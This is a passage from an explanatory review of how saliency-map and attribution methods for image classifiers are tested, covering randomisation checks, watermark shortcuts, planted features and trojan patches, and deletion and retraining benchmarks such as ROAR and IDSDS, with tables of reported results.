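Judging heatmaps by eye is therefore risky, because the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "junco". But a heatmap that looks like an edge detector's output isn't necessarily wrong. The small network's gradient is different at edges, so a heatmap that shows them is accurate.

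### Why the task matters

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that heatmaps for a trained network and a random one can look the same and both be right. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network has to use it, and a random network that forms a reasonable representation of the picture could also depend mainly on it. They think ImageNet photographs may have a similar problem, because most contain one centred object.

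They put the argument in the form of a causal graph with four variables. The task T, meaning a collection of images with their labels, influences both the image X and the trained network M. The image and the network together determine the heatmap S. Besides the direct arrow from M to S, there is thus a roundabout path from M back to T, on to X and then to S. The usual remedy for such a "back-door" path is to compute the effect separately for each task and take the average:

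Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test covers only the task the images came with.

Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, which seems slightly off. Adebayo and colleagues changed the weights and held the image fixed, so only the weights can explain a difference between the heatmaps before and after. The better point is that how much the heatmap changes depends on the task, and one would expect little change for pictures with a single object.

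Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something plainly visible. In the first, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones. For a whole digit, guided backpropagation produced a clearly different heatmap for this network than for a random network.

In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

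The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and one from a second group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. After fine-tuning, a network reached about 77% accuracy. For a picture of an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to this network, but highlighted both when applied to a random network or one that had not yet learned the task.

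So guided backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least when the difference is as large as ignoring half the picture. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps judged by eye, although here the experimenters knew which object determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld did not repeat the test with shuffled labels, but the same objection weakens it too, because a network that memorises random labels for digits still has only the digits to use.

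The original result with Inception v3 is harder to dismiss. Randomising the weights destroyed the network's ability to recognise a junco, but the heatmap stayed the same. Someone who uses guided backpropagation to look for a fault in a network therefore can't assume that the heatmap will show it. But the plain gradient also passed all the new tests, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that randomisation may be too weak a test to show which of the two methods is better.

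### The watermark on the horse photographs

A famous success for heatmaps also involved comparing two classifiers on the same pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One classifier was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of many small patches of an image. Both were good at recognising horses.

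Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different heatmaps for the two models on certain photographs. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and no one had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the Fisher vector model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

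They then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits established that the tag caused the label. The heatmap showed where to cut, which is valuable when nobody looks through the whole collection.

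The neural network in the study was the classifier that did not need the tag, but another network may have learned to use it. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG16 network trained on the same collection, whose heatmap for a horse photograph gave high relevance to the watermark in the corner. The heatmap was deliberately cautious, using the low end of a range of plausible scores for each pixel. This makes the highlight less likely to be a fluke of one heatmap, but doesn't show what happens to the "horse" score without the watermark.

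Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated the search by sorting heatmaps into clusters, a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. The Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of the sport. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

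For the deep network, the clusters revealed a shortcut in a different class, aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. A person who looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so here too an edit supports the heatmap.

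It is less clear how well SpRAy works on other data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested it on small datasets in which a misleading feature almost always appeared with the class. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few pictures broke the pattern, the cases where help would be most useful. The study also found that methods for removing shortcuts generally worked better if they used explanations of the network. But the most consistent of these methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation, expands the training set with pictures altered to flip the classifier's decision, so its success supports editing images more than it supports heatmaps.

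### One watermark and three training sets

A source tag has sharp edges and stands out from its background, so relevance propagation might have highlighted it for any classifier. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, which is evidence against this, but the two classifiers differed too much in design for a clean comparison.

Clark and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with networks that had the same design and differed in their training images. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and laid a translucent white logo with some text over the upper part of some of them. They made three versions of the collection:

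- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random divisions of the pictures and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the percentage of cat–dog pairs in which the network gave the dog the higher "dog" score (the AUROC, multiplied by 100), for which guessing would give 50.

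| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks had clearly learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. They had the best score in the table when the watermark still indicated a dog, and their score fell by 13 points when it no longer did. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three versions.

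Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. Using the absolute values of the scores, they divided the average over the pixels that the watermark covers by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark's pixels scored the same as the picture's average, and 2 means that they scored twice as high. The next table shows the average ratios for cat pictures. Those for dog pictures were similar.

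| Method | Confounded: with / without watermark | Balanced: with / without | No watermark in training: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
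| Relevance propagation, separate signs | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |

(Deconvolution is the method Zeiler and Fergus used to trace feature maps back to pixels. Gradient SHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that approximates Shapley values. The last row uses a rule that treats positive and negative terms separately.)

In most cases, the watermark got about twice the average heat, whether or not it was related to the class in training. An edge detector gave it 1.79 times the average. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence in the picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its relative importance. Whether the network's training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions made little difference.

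Clark and colleagues conclude that the heat comes mainly from salience (how much something stands out in the picture) and only slightly from what the network has learned. Two further experiments seem to support this conclusion. In the first, they reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on the new code were about as accurate as those trained on the old one. But Gradient SHAP and the basic rule of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less heat than it got without the watermark. So did integrated gradients, except with networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the other relevance rule still gave the area more heat when it had the watermark.

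The second experiment used 15,000 pictures each of animals and vehicles, and varied the lightness of the whole picture. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The scores of networks trained on it fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced pictures. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, so Clark and colleagues could measure how much of the heat went to lightness. For every method except deconvolution, brighter pictures had more heat on lightness and darker pictures had less, regardless of how the networks had been trained.

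### Uninformative or unused

These experiments show convincingly that the pixels a heatmap highlights can differ from the pixels that are informative about the class. The heatmaps may still be right about what affects the networks, since an output can depend on pixels that carry no information about the class.

The networks trained without watermarks are the clearest case. Within each division of the data, the three test sets contain the same photographs and differ only in their watermarks. These networks scored 89.8 on the clean photographs, 87.1 when half of them had a watermark, and 84.7 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. The watermarks must have changed the outputs, because nothing else changed. The second drop also suggests that a watermark tended to make these networks less likely to classify a picture as a dog. Their training data contained no watermarks, so a watermark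 was uninformative in every sense, yet it affected their decisions. All five methods gave watermarks more heat for these networks than for any others, which is at least the right direction for a heatmap that tracks effects.

The steady scores in the table don't show whether the balanced networks ignore the watermark. A network could either ignore it or detect it and subtract it from the picture underneath, as with the suppressors described earlier, and both would produce those scores. The direct test is to run a network on the same picture with and without the watermark and compare the logits. Clark and colleagues already had such pairs, which they made to compare heatmaps.

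The figures for explained variation have the same weakness. Adding a watermark changes the image but may also change how the network responds. If all three groups of networks respond to the watermark, an accurate heatmap would show more heat on it in all three. Training did matter, explaining between 8% and 31% of the variation across the three groups together, and Clark and colleagues say they can't completely dismiss the influence of informativeness or novelty.

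Taking absolute values may also have hidden some of the difference between the networks. In the confounded networks, the watermark would presumably count consistently towards "dog". In the balanced networks, it might count for "dog" in one picture and for "cat" in the next, or for one class in some pixels and against it in others. Without the signs, these cases look alike. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, the signs changed first, while the absolute values continued to follow the picture. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance in general, not importance for one class, and many published heatmaps do the same. Their result applies to those maps, but signed maps might do better.

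The results with reversed colours have a simpler explanation than salience. The baseline for integrated gradients was zero, which means black in the ordinary colour code and white in the reversed one. A white watermark is far from black and close to white, so it gets less heat when the colours are reversed. The lightness results fit the same explanation, since a brighter picture is further from zero. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, and it is the only method that failed to follow brightness in both experiments. This is still a serious problem, because users may not know which colour code or baseline a heatmap depends on. But it is a fault in how the methods define importance, and doesn't show that their heatmaps don't depend on the network.

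The confounded networks depended heavily on the watermark, while the balanced ones did about as well with it as without it. Yet integrated gradients gave the watermark 1.89 times the average heat in the confounded networks and 1.72 times in the balanced ones, so no one could tell the two apart by looking at a heatmap. The watermark also got less heat in the confounded networks than in networks trained without it, though the confounded networks' scores fell further when the watermark's meaning changed. A bright watermark on a heatmap is therefore a reason to edit the watermark and see what happens, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it isn't enough to show that a network has learned a shortcut.

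The study is narrower than its title, which refers to machine learning explanations in general. It tests five methods at their default settings on small convolutional networks with two classes, and does not include Grad-CAM, the plain gradient or occlusion.

### Networks with regions cut off from the output

No one knows exactly what the cat and dog networks use, so the evidence from them is open to dispute. A few researchers have built networks where at least part of what the network uses is known for certain.

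Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), arranged four photographs in a square and changed the network so that each photograph was connected only to its own set of logits. The logits for the top left photograph could not depend on the other three, so any heat on those three in its heatmap was a mistake, whatever they contained. The bottom right photograph was from the same class as the top left one, to make this mistake more likely.

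The gradient, guided backpropagation, input times gradient and integrated gradients were all nearly perfect, because the gradient is exactly zero where there is no connection. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the network's output. RISE, which covers the picture with many random masks and averages the results, was less reliable. It gave some heat to pixels in a disconnected photograph if they happened to share masks with pixels that mattered.

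Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs of the same class. It gives each feature map one weight for all positions, so a map that responds to a certain breed of dog highlights both dogs, even though only one can affect the logit. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients over positions, did not produce this error.

These results nearly reverse those of the randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. The two sets of results are compatible because Grad-CAM depends on the trained weights but can put heat in the wrong place. Guided backpropagation puts no heat on unconnected pixels, but its heat on connected pixels may depend more on the image than on the weights.

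Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, in which all four photographs could affect every logit. Grad-CAM was much better than the gradient methods at placing heat on the photograph of the right class, but it usually goes back only to the last convolutional layer, so it has far less of the network to explain. When all the methods were applied to that layer, input times gradient and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Heat on a photograph of another class may also be correct in an ordinary network, because that photograph can affect the logit. In one example with two breeds of dog, occlusion showed that the dog at the bottom right affected the logit for the breed at the top left.

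Disconnection shows where heat should not be. It can't show which pixels within the connected photograph deserve the heat, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planted features

To test whether heatmaps highlight what a network uses, researchers can plant something in the images and force the network to use it. But even if every cancer scan in a dataset has a watermark, a network might learn to recognise the cancer itself and not use the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), found this kind of problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. Its makers had assumed that the network relied on the backgrounds, but a network trained on those pictures could do well using the animals alone.

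Their solution is to spoil the original labels. Each label in a two-class problem keeps its value with probability r and otherwise flips. A network that uses only the original content of the pictures can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

Next, they alter the pictures according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. A network that does clearly better than p* on a large test set must be using the alteration. With r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the new labels, and p* is 50%.

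Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on photographs of easily confused bird species. The planted feature was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue, confined to part of the picture. Seventy of the networks got more than 95% of the test pictures right, so they depended almost entirely on the planted feature, and nearly all the heat in their heatmaps should have fallen on the altered region.

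None of the five methods achieved this consistently. They were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs on partly hidden copies of the picture). SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of its heat on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the picture. A map with evenly spread heat would have put 40% there. The share of heat on the planted feature should have grown as the networks learned to rely on it during training, but it grew consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

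The standard of nearly 100% may be too strict for some of the alterations. A network might detect that part of a picture is unusually bright or blurred by comparing it with its surroundings. The surrounding pixels would then affect the output even though they aren't informative by themselves, so some heat on them would be correct. This argument is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the picture.

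The methods were also better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. When only one class has a watermark, an empty corner is good evidence for the other class, so the heatmap for an unmarked picture should highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a method like LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily add one. This fits the figures from Clark and colleagues, where a missing watermark was a sign of a cat in the confounded networks, yet the area where it would have been got only about average heat.

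Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to look for unknown shortcuts. The developer would train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check that the method finds it.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a similar test with trojans, faults deliberately trained into a network. They pasted small patches into about one in 3,000 training images and changed their labels. A smiley face anywhere in a picture then made the network classify it as a bullfrog 96% of the time, and a green star on a wallet made the network classify the picture as an orangutan 98% of the time. They applied 16 attribution methods to patched pictures, on two types of network, and measured how closely each heatmap matched the outline of the patch.

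Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector. The gradient, LIME and a few others did modestly better on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently. The measure is demanding because it rewards a map for covering the whole patch and nothing else. If the network recognised the smiley face by its mouth, a map that marked only the mouth would be accurate but score lower. The green star worked only on wallets, so some heat on the wallet would also be justified. Even so, an engineer who didn't already know about the patch would have had trouble finding it with most of these maps.

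Occlusion has an advantage in this test, since covering the patch removes what triggers the fault. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion may do worse on other faults, because it works poorly on very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

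## Removing pixels from a trained classifier

Occlusion did well at finding the planted patches, and researchers can also use it to check heatmaps from other methods. If the highlighted pixels cause the decision, removing them should change the output more than removing the same number of other pixels.

### The deletion test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general test for photographs. Bach and colleagues had already tried a simpler version, flipping pixels one by one in images of handwritten digits. The deletion test has five steps:

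1. Rank the regions of the image by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with a baseline, run the network again and record the score of the class.
3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones removed, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the class score against the number of regions removed. This plot is the deletion curve.
5. Repeat the procedure with the regions in random order, and compare the two curves.

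A good heatmap should make the curve fall early. Samek and colleagues measure this with the average drop over all the steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k from 0 to L

Here L is the number of regions removed, f(x₀) is the score of the intact image and f(xₖ) is the score after k removals. The final figure is an average over many images.

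Suppose an image has four regions, and the network adds their contributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1 to get its score.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Random order (average) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Reverse order | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3.4 |

An insertion curve starts instead from an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a good heatmap makes the score rise early. In the example, the correct order gives scores of 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Deletion tests whether pixels are necessary for the score and insertion tests whether they are sufficient, but both check only the sets of pixels that a single ranking produces.

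Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three collections and filled the 100 highest-ranked regions of each image with random colours. Each region was 9 by 9 pixels, and together they covered about 16% of the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the researchers had developed, did best on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The gradient did worst, and on one collection of scenes it did worse than replacing regions in random order. But random colours are a large change, so this result doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about the small changes it measures.

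### Traced outlines and borrowed heatmaps

Two early studies used the test for more unusual comparisons. In *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels*, Koh, Samek and colleagues (2016) worked with photographs in which people had traced the objects' outlines. They gave random colours to the pixels on these outlines and measured the classifier's score for the object. They then did the same with an equal number of the highest-ranked pixels in a heatmap.

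| Pixels given random colours | Average class score |
|---|---|
| None | 10.20 |
| Traced outlines | 7.73 |
| Highest-ranked by deconvolution | 5.68 |
| Highest-ranked by relevance propagation | 1.73 |

The heatmap pixels clearly mattered more to this classifier than the outlines did. Koh and colleagues think it relied mostly on textures and edges inside the objects, such as a car's windows or a cat's face. The result is good evidence that a heatmap can pick out pixels with a large effect even where it disagrees with a human drawing. It is weaker evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently, because the people traced where each object ended, not what they recognised it by. The comparison also did not include randomly chosen pixels.

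In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets, which give an accurate heatmap without a separate method for producing one. A BagNet scores each small window of an image separately for each class, then averages the scores to get the class's logit, ignoring how the windows are arranged. A map of these scores therefore shows exactly how much each window contributed to the logit. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among the BagNet's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

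Brendel and Bethge then used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They masked the 100 highest-ranked patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability of the class that had been in the lead. Lower numbers mean more damage. (DeepLIFT is a relative of relevance propagation that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image.)

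| Source of the heatmap | Tested on VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
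| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

The borrowed heatmaps predicted the damage from deleting pixels better than heatmaps computed from the tested network itself, except that DeepLIFT beat the 33-pixel BagNet on VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge conclude that ordinary networks rely on much the same local details as BagNets. That seems plausible, but the result also shows that a heatmap can do very well on the deletion test without containing any information about the particular network being tested. A good result therefore doesn't show that the heatmap would reveal a fault specific to that network.

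### Strange images

The main objection to the deletion test is that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of this on a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images altered in this way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

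Covering the pixels caused the fall, but it is unclear whether this was because the network lost evidence or because the cover added something odd to the image. Only a loss of evidence would show that the network had been using the covered pixels to recognise the object.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how networks classify images with parts removed. When they blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they chose. A picture covered in black squares can resemble a crossword puzzle. Across ImageNet, blacking out a random half of each image pushed the predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of the image blacked out, the new labels had little to do with the original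 ones. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

They also compared the ResNet with a vision transformer. With a transformer, an experimenter can leave some image patches out of the computation without replacing them. The transformer usually kept its label even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the label changed, the new one tended to be related to the old one.

The bias can make the deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues ran a version of the test on the ResNet using LIME heatmaps made for the ResNet itself, for an identical network trained from different starting weights, and for the transformer, as well as random heatmaps. Removing the top regions changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate with all four sets. When they tested the transformer, leaving patches out instead of blacking them out, its own heatmaps did best and random ones did badly.

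The other baselines people have used, such as random colours, noise and blur, don't obviously solve the problem, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for any of them. The choice of baseline affects heatmaps as well as tests of heatmaps, because LIME makes its heatmaps by hiding regions. When Jain and colleagues made LIME heatmaps for the ResNet with eight different baseline colours, the top-ranked regions agreed little more than random choices would. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. It recommends blurring or inpainting, which fills the hole with plausible content.

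### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network so that the damaged images would be familiar to it. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the same attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Heatmaps are judged better if the new network is less accurate. They ran the test on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for every setting.

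The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Ordinary SmoothGrad was also worse than random, but two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across the copies. Squaring the scores of the basic methods, which removes their signs, moved them from below random to slightly above it.

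These results became well known as evidence against popular heatmaps. But ROAR tests a different network, trained after the heatmaps were made. Suppose a classifier recognises horse photographs only by a source tag in the corner, and an accurate heatmap marks the tag. ROAR removes the tag from every photograph and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy hardly falls, so ROAR gives the accurate heatmap a poor score.

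Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant information can hide the effect of removing pixels. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. To illustrate the benefits of retraining, they use artificial data in which each example has 16 inputs, four of which carry information about the class. They ranked the inputs in what they call the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, removing the top-ranked inputs quickly ruined a linear classifier's accuracy, which made the bad ranking look accurate. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the informative inputs began to be removed.

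However, the 12 uninformative inputs in this example are suppressors. All 16 inputs contain the same random noise, and the linear classifier uses the 12 to cancel it in the other four. The ranking is the worst possible guide to which inputs are informative, but not to which inputs the original classifier used. Both tests were therefore correct, because the deletion test measured the classifier's use of the inputs and ROAR measured how informative they are.

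Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a heatmap can get a better ROAR score by containing less information about the network. In essence, their counterexample uses images with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, labelled with the value of the left one. Half of the networks rely on the left pixel and half, wrongly, on the right one. Accurate heatmaps mark the pixel each network relies on. A new network trained without the left pixel can only guess, while one trained without the right pixel is always correct, so the average accuracy is 75%. A fake heatmap that marks the left pixel for every network lowers the average to 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

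Others have drawn the same distinction. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way of generating baselines, used ROAR but said it indicates whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), Phang, Park and Geras trained a program to draw masks, either for one fixed classifier or for a pool of classifiers that kept learning from the masked images. They warn that masks made for the pool may be inadequate for interpreting any specific classifier, since they cover whatever a classifier could use.

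### Clues in the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. If a heatmap marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch of plain colour, and a new network may be able to name the species from its outline. This is mask leakage. In terms of information theory, the mask M leaks information about the class C to the extent that knowing M reduces uncertainty about C:

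I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

where H measures uncertainty. If the masks are equally likely in every class, the two terms are equal and nothing leaks. Mask leakage may be part of the reason why the basic methods did worse than random in ROAR, because randomly scattered holes have no outline to learn from.

Rong and colleagues identified the problem in 2022 and proposed a corrected test, ROAD (remove and debias). It fills in removed pixels differently, so that the altered images stay closer to ordinary ones and the mask's shape affects the score less.

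Blurring a heatmap can improve its ROAR and ROAD scores. Song and colleagues tested two kinds of smoothing on nine types of map, using three collections of images and three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons for each kind. The smoothing used only the map itself, so it couldn't add information about the network. One kind improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76, and the other improved them in 76 and 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's heatmaps brought its ROAR result level with that of Grad-CAM.

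This doesn't quite prove that the scores are misleading. Smoothing can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information, and it could do the same for a noisy heatmap. A second experiment by Song and colleagues is more convincing because it involves no heatmaps. They removed part of each bird photograph, either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle, and retrained the classifier.

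| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Removing a solid block of pixels damages classification far more than removing scattered pixels, presumably because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. Any method that produces compact blobs therefore has an advantage unrelated to the network. Across the unsmoothed maps, a simple measure of how blurry the masks were accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the collection and the level of removal. This advantage probably also helped the BagNets, which score whole windows, against methods that score each pixel separately.

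### Deleting one patch at a time

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) introduces the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), a test that retrains the network only slightly and without using any heatmap.

1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 patches.
2. Continue training the finished network (fine-tuning) for 30 passes through the training images. Half of the images have one randomly chosen patch replaced with zeros, which after the usual preprocessing means the average colour. The other half are intact.
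3. Delete each of the 16 patches of a test image in turn, and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Add up the heatmap scores inside each patch.
5. Compare the two lists of 16 numbers with Spearman's rank correlation, and average the result over all the test images.

The correlation is 1 if the heatmap and the deletions rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are in reverse order. For example, with four patches, a heatmap that swapped the top two but matched the deletions on the other two would score 0.8.

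The fine-tuning in step 2 addresses several of the earlier objections. It trains the network on images with one patch missing, mixed with intact images in the same proportion as in the test, so images with a missing patch are no longer out-of-domain. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position can't reveal the class. The fine-tuning doesn't depend on any attribution method, so the same network can be used to compare them all.

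Fine-tuning mostly improved accuracy on intact images, and any drops were small. The "worst patch" columns give the accuracy after Hesse and colleagues deleted from each image the patch whose removal most harmed its classification.

| Network | Intact: before | Intact: after | Worst patch deleted: before | Worst patch deleted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% |
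| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.88% | 75.81% | 34.13% | 38.26% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 47.36% | 55.21% |

Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 lost about 34 percentage points when the worst patch was deleted. Afterwards, it lost 23. Fine-tuning on such images therefore removed roughly a third of the damage, even though only a sixteenth of each picture was missing. Some of that third was presumably because the images had been unfamiliar, and the rest may be because the network learned to use other evidence when a patch is absent.

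Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. The next table gives the IDSDS of 21 of them and their scores on two tests without fine-tuning. One is the same single-patch test on the original ResNet-50, and the other is a deletion test that removes patches cumulatively. Higher is better in every column, but the last column has a different scale. "Absolute" means that the signs of the attribution scores were dropped.

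| Method | IDSDS | Single patch, original network | Cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (its own heatmap) | 0.797 | – | – |
| B-cos ResNet-50 (its own heatmap) | 0.314 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
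| Layer-CAM | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Gradient, absolute | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline, absolute | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, absolute | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad | 0.102 | 0.220 | 0.510 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
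| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, absolute | 0.073 | 0.164 | 0.286 |
| Input × gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
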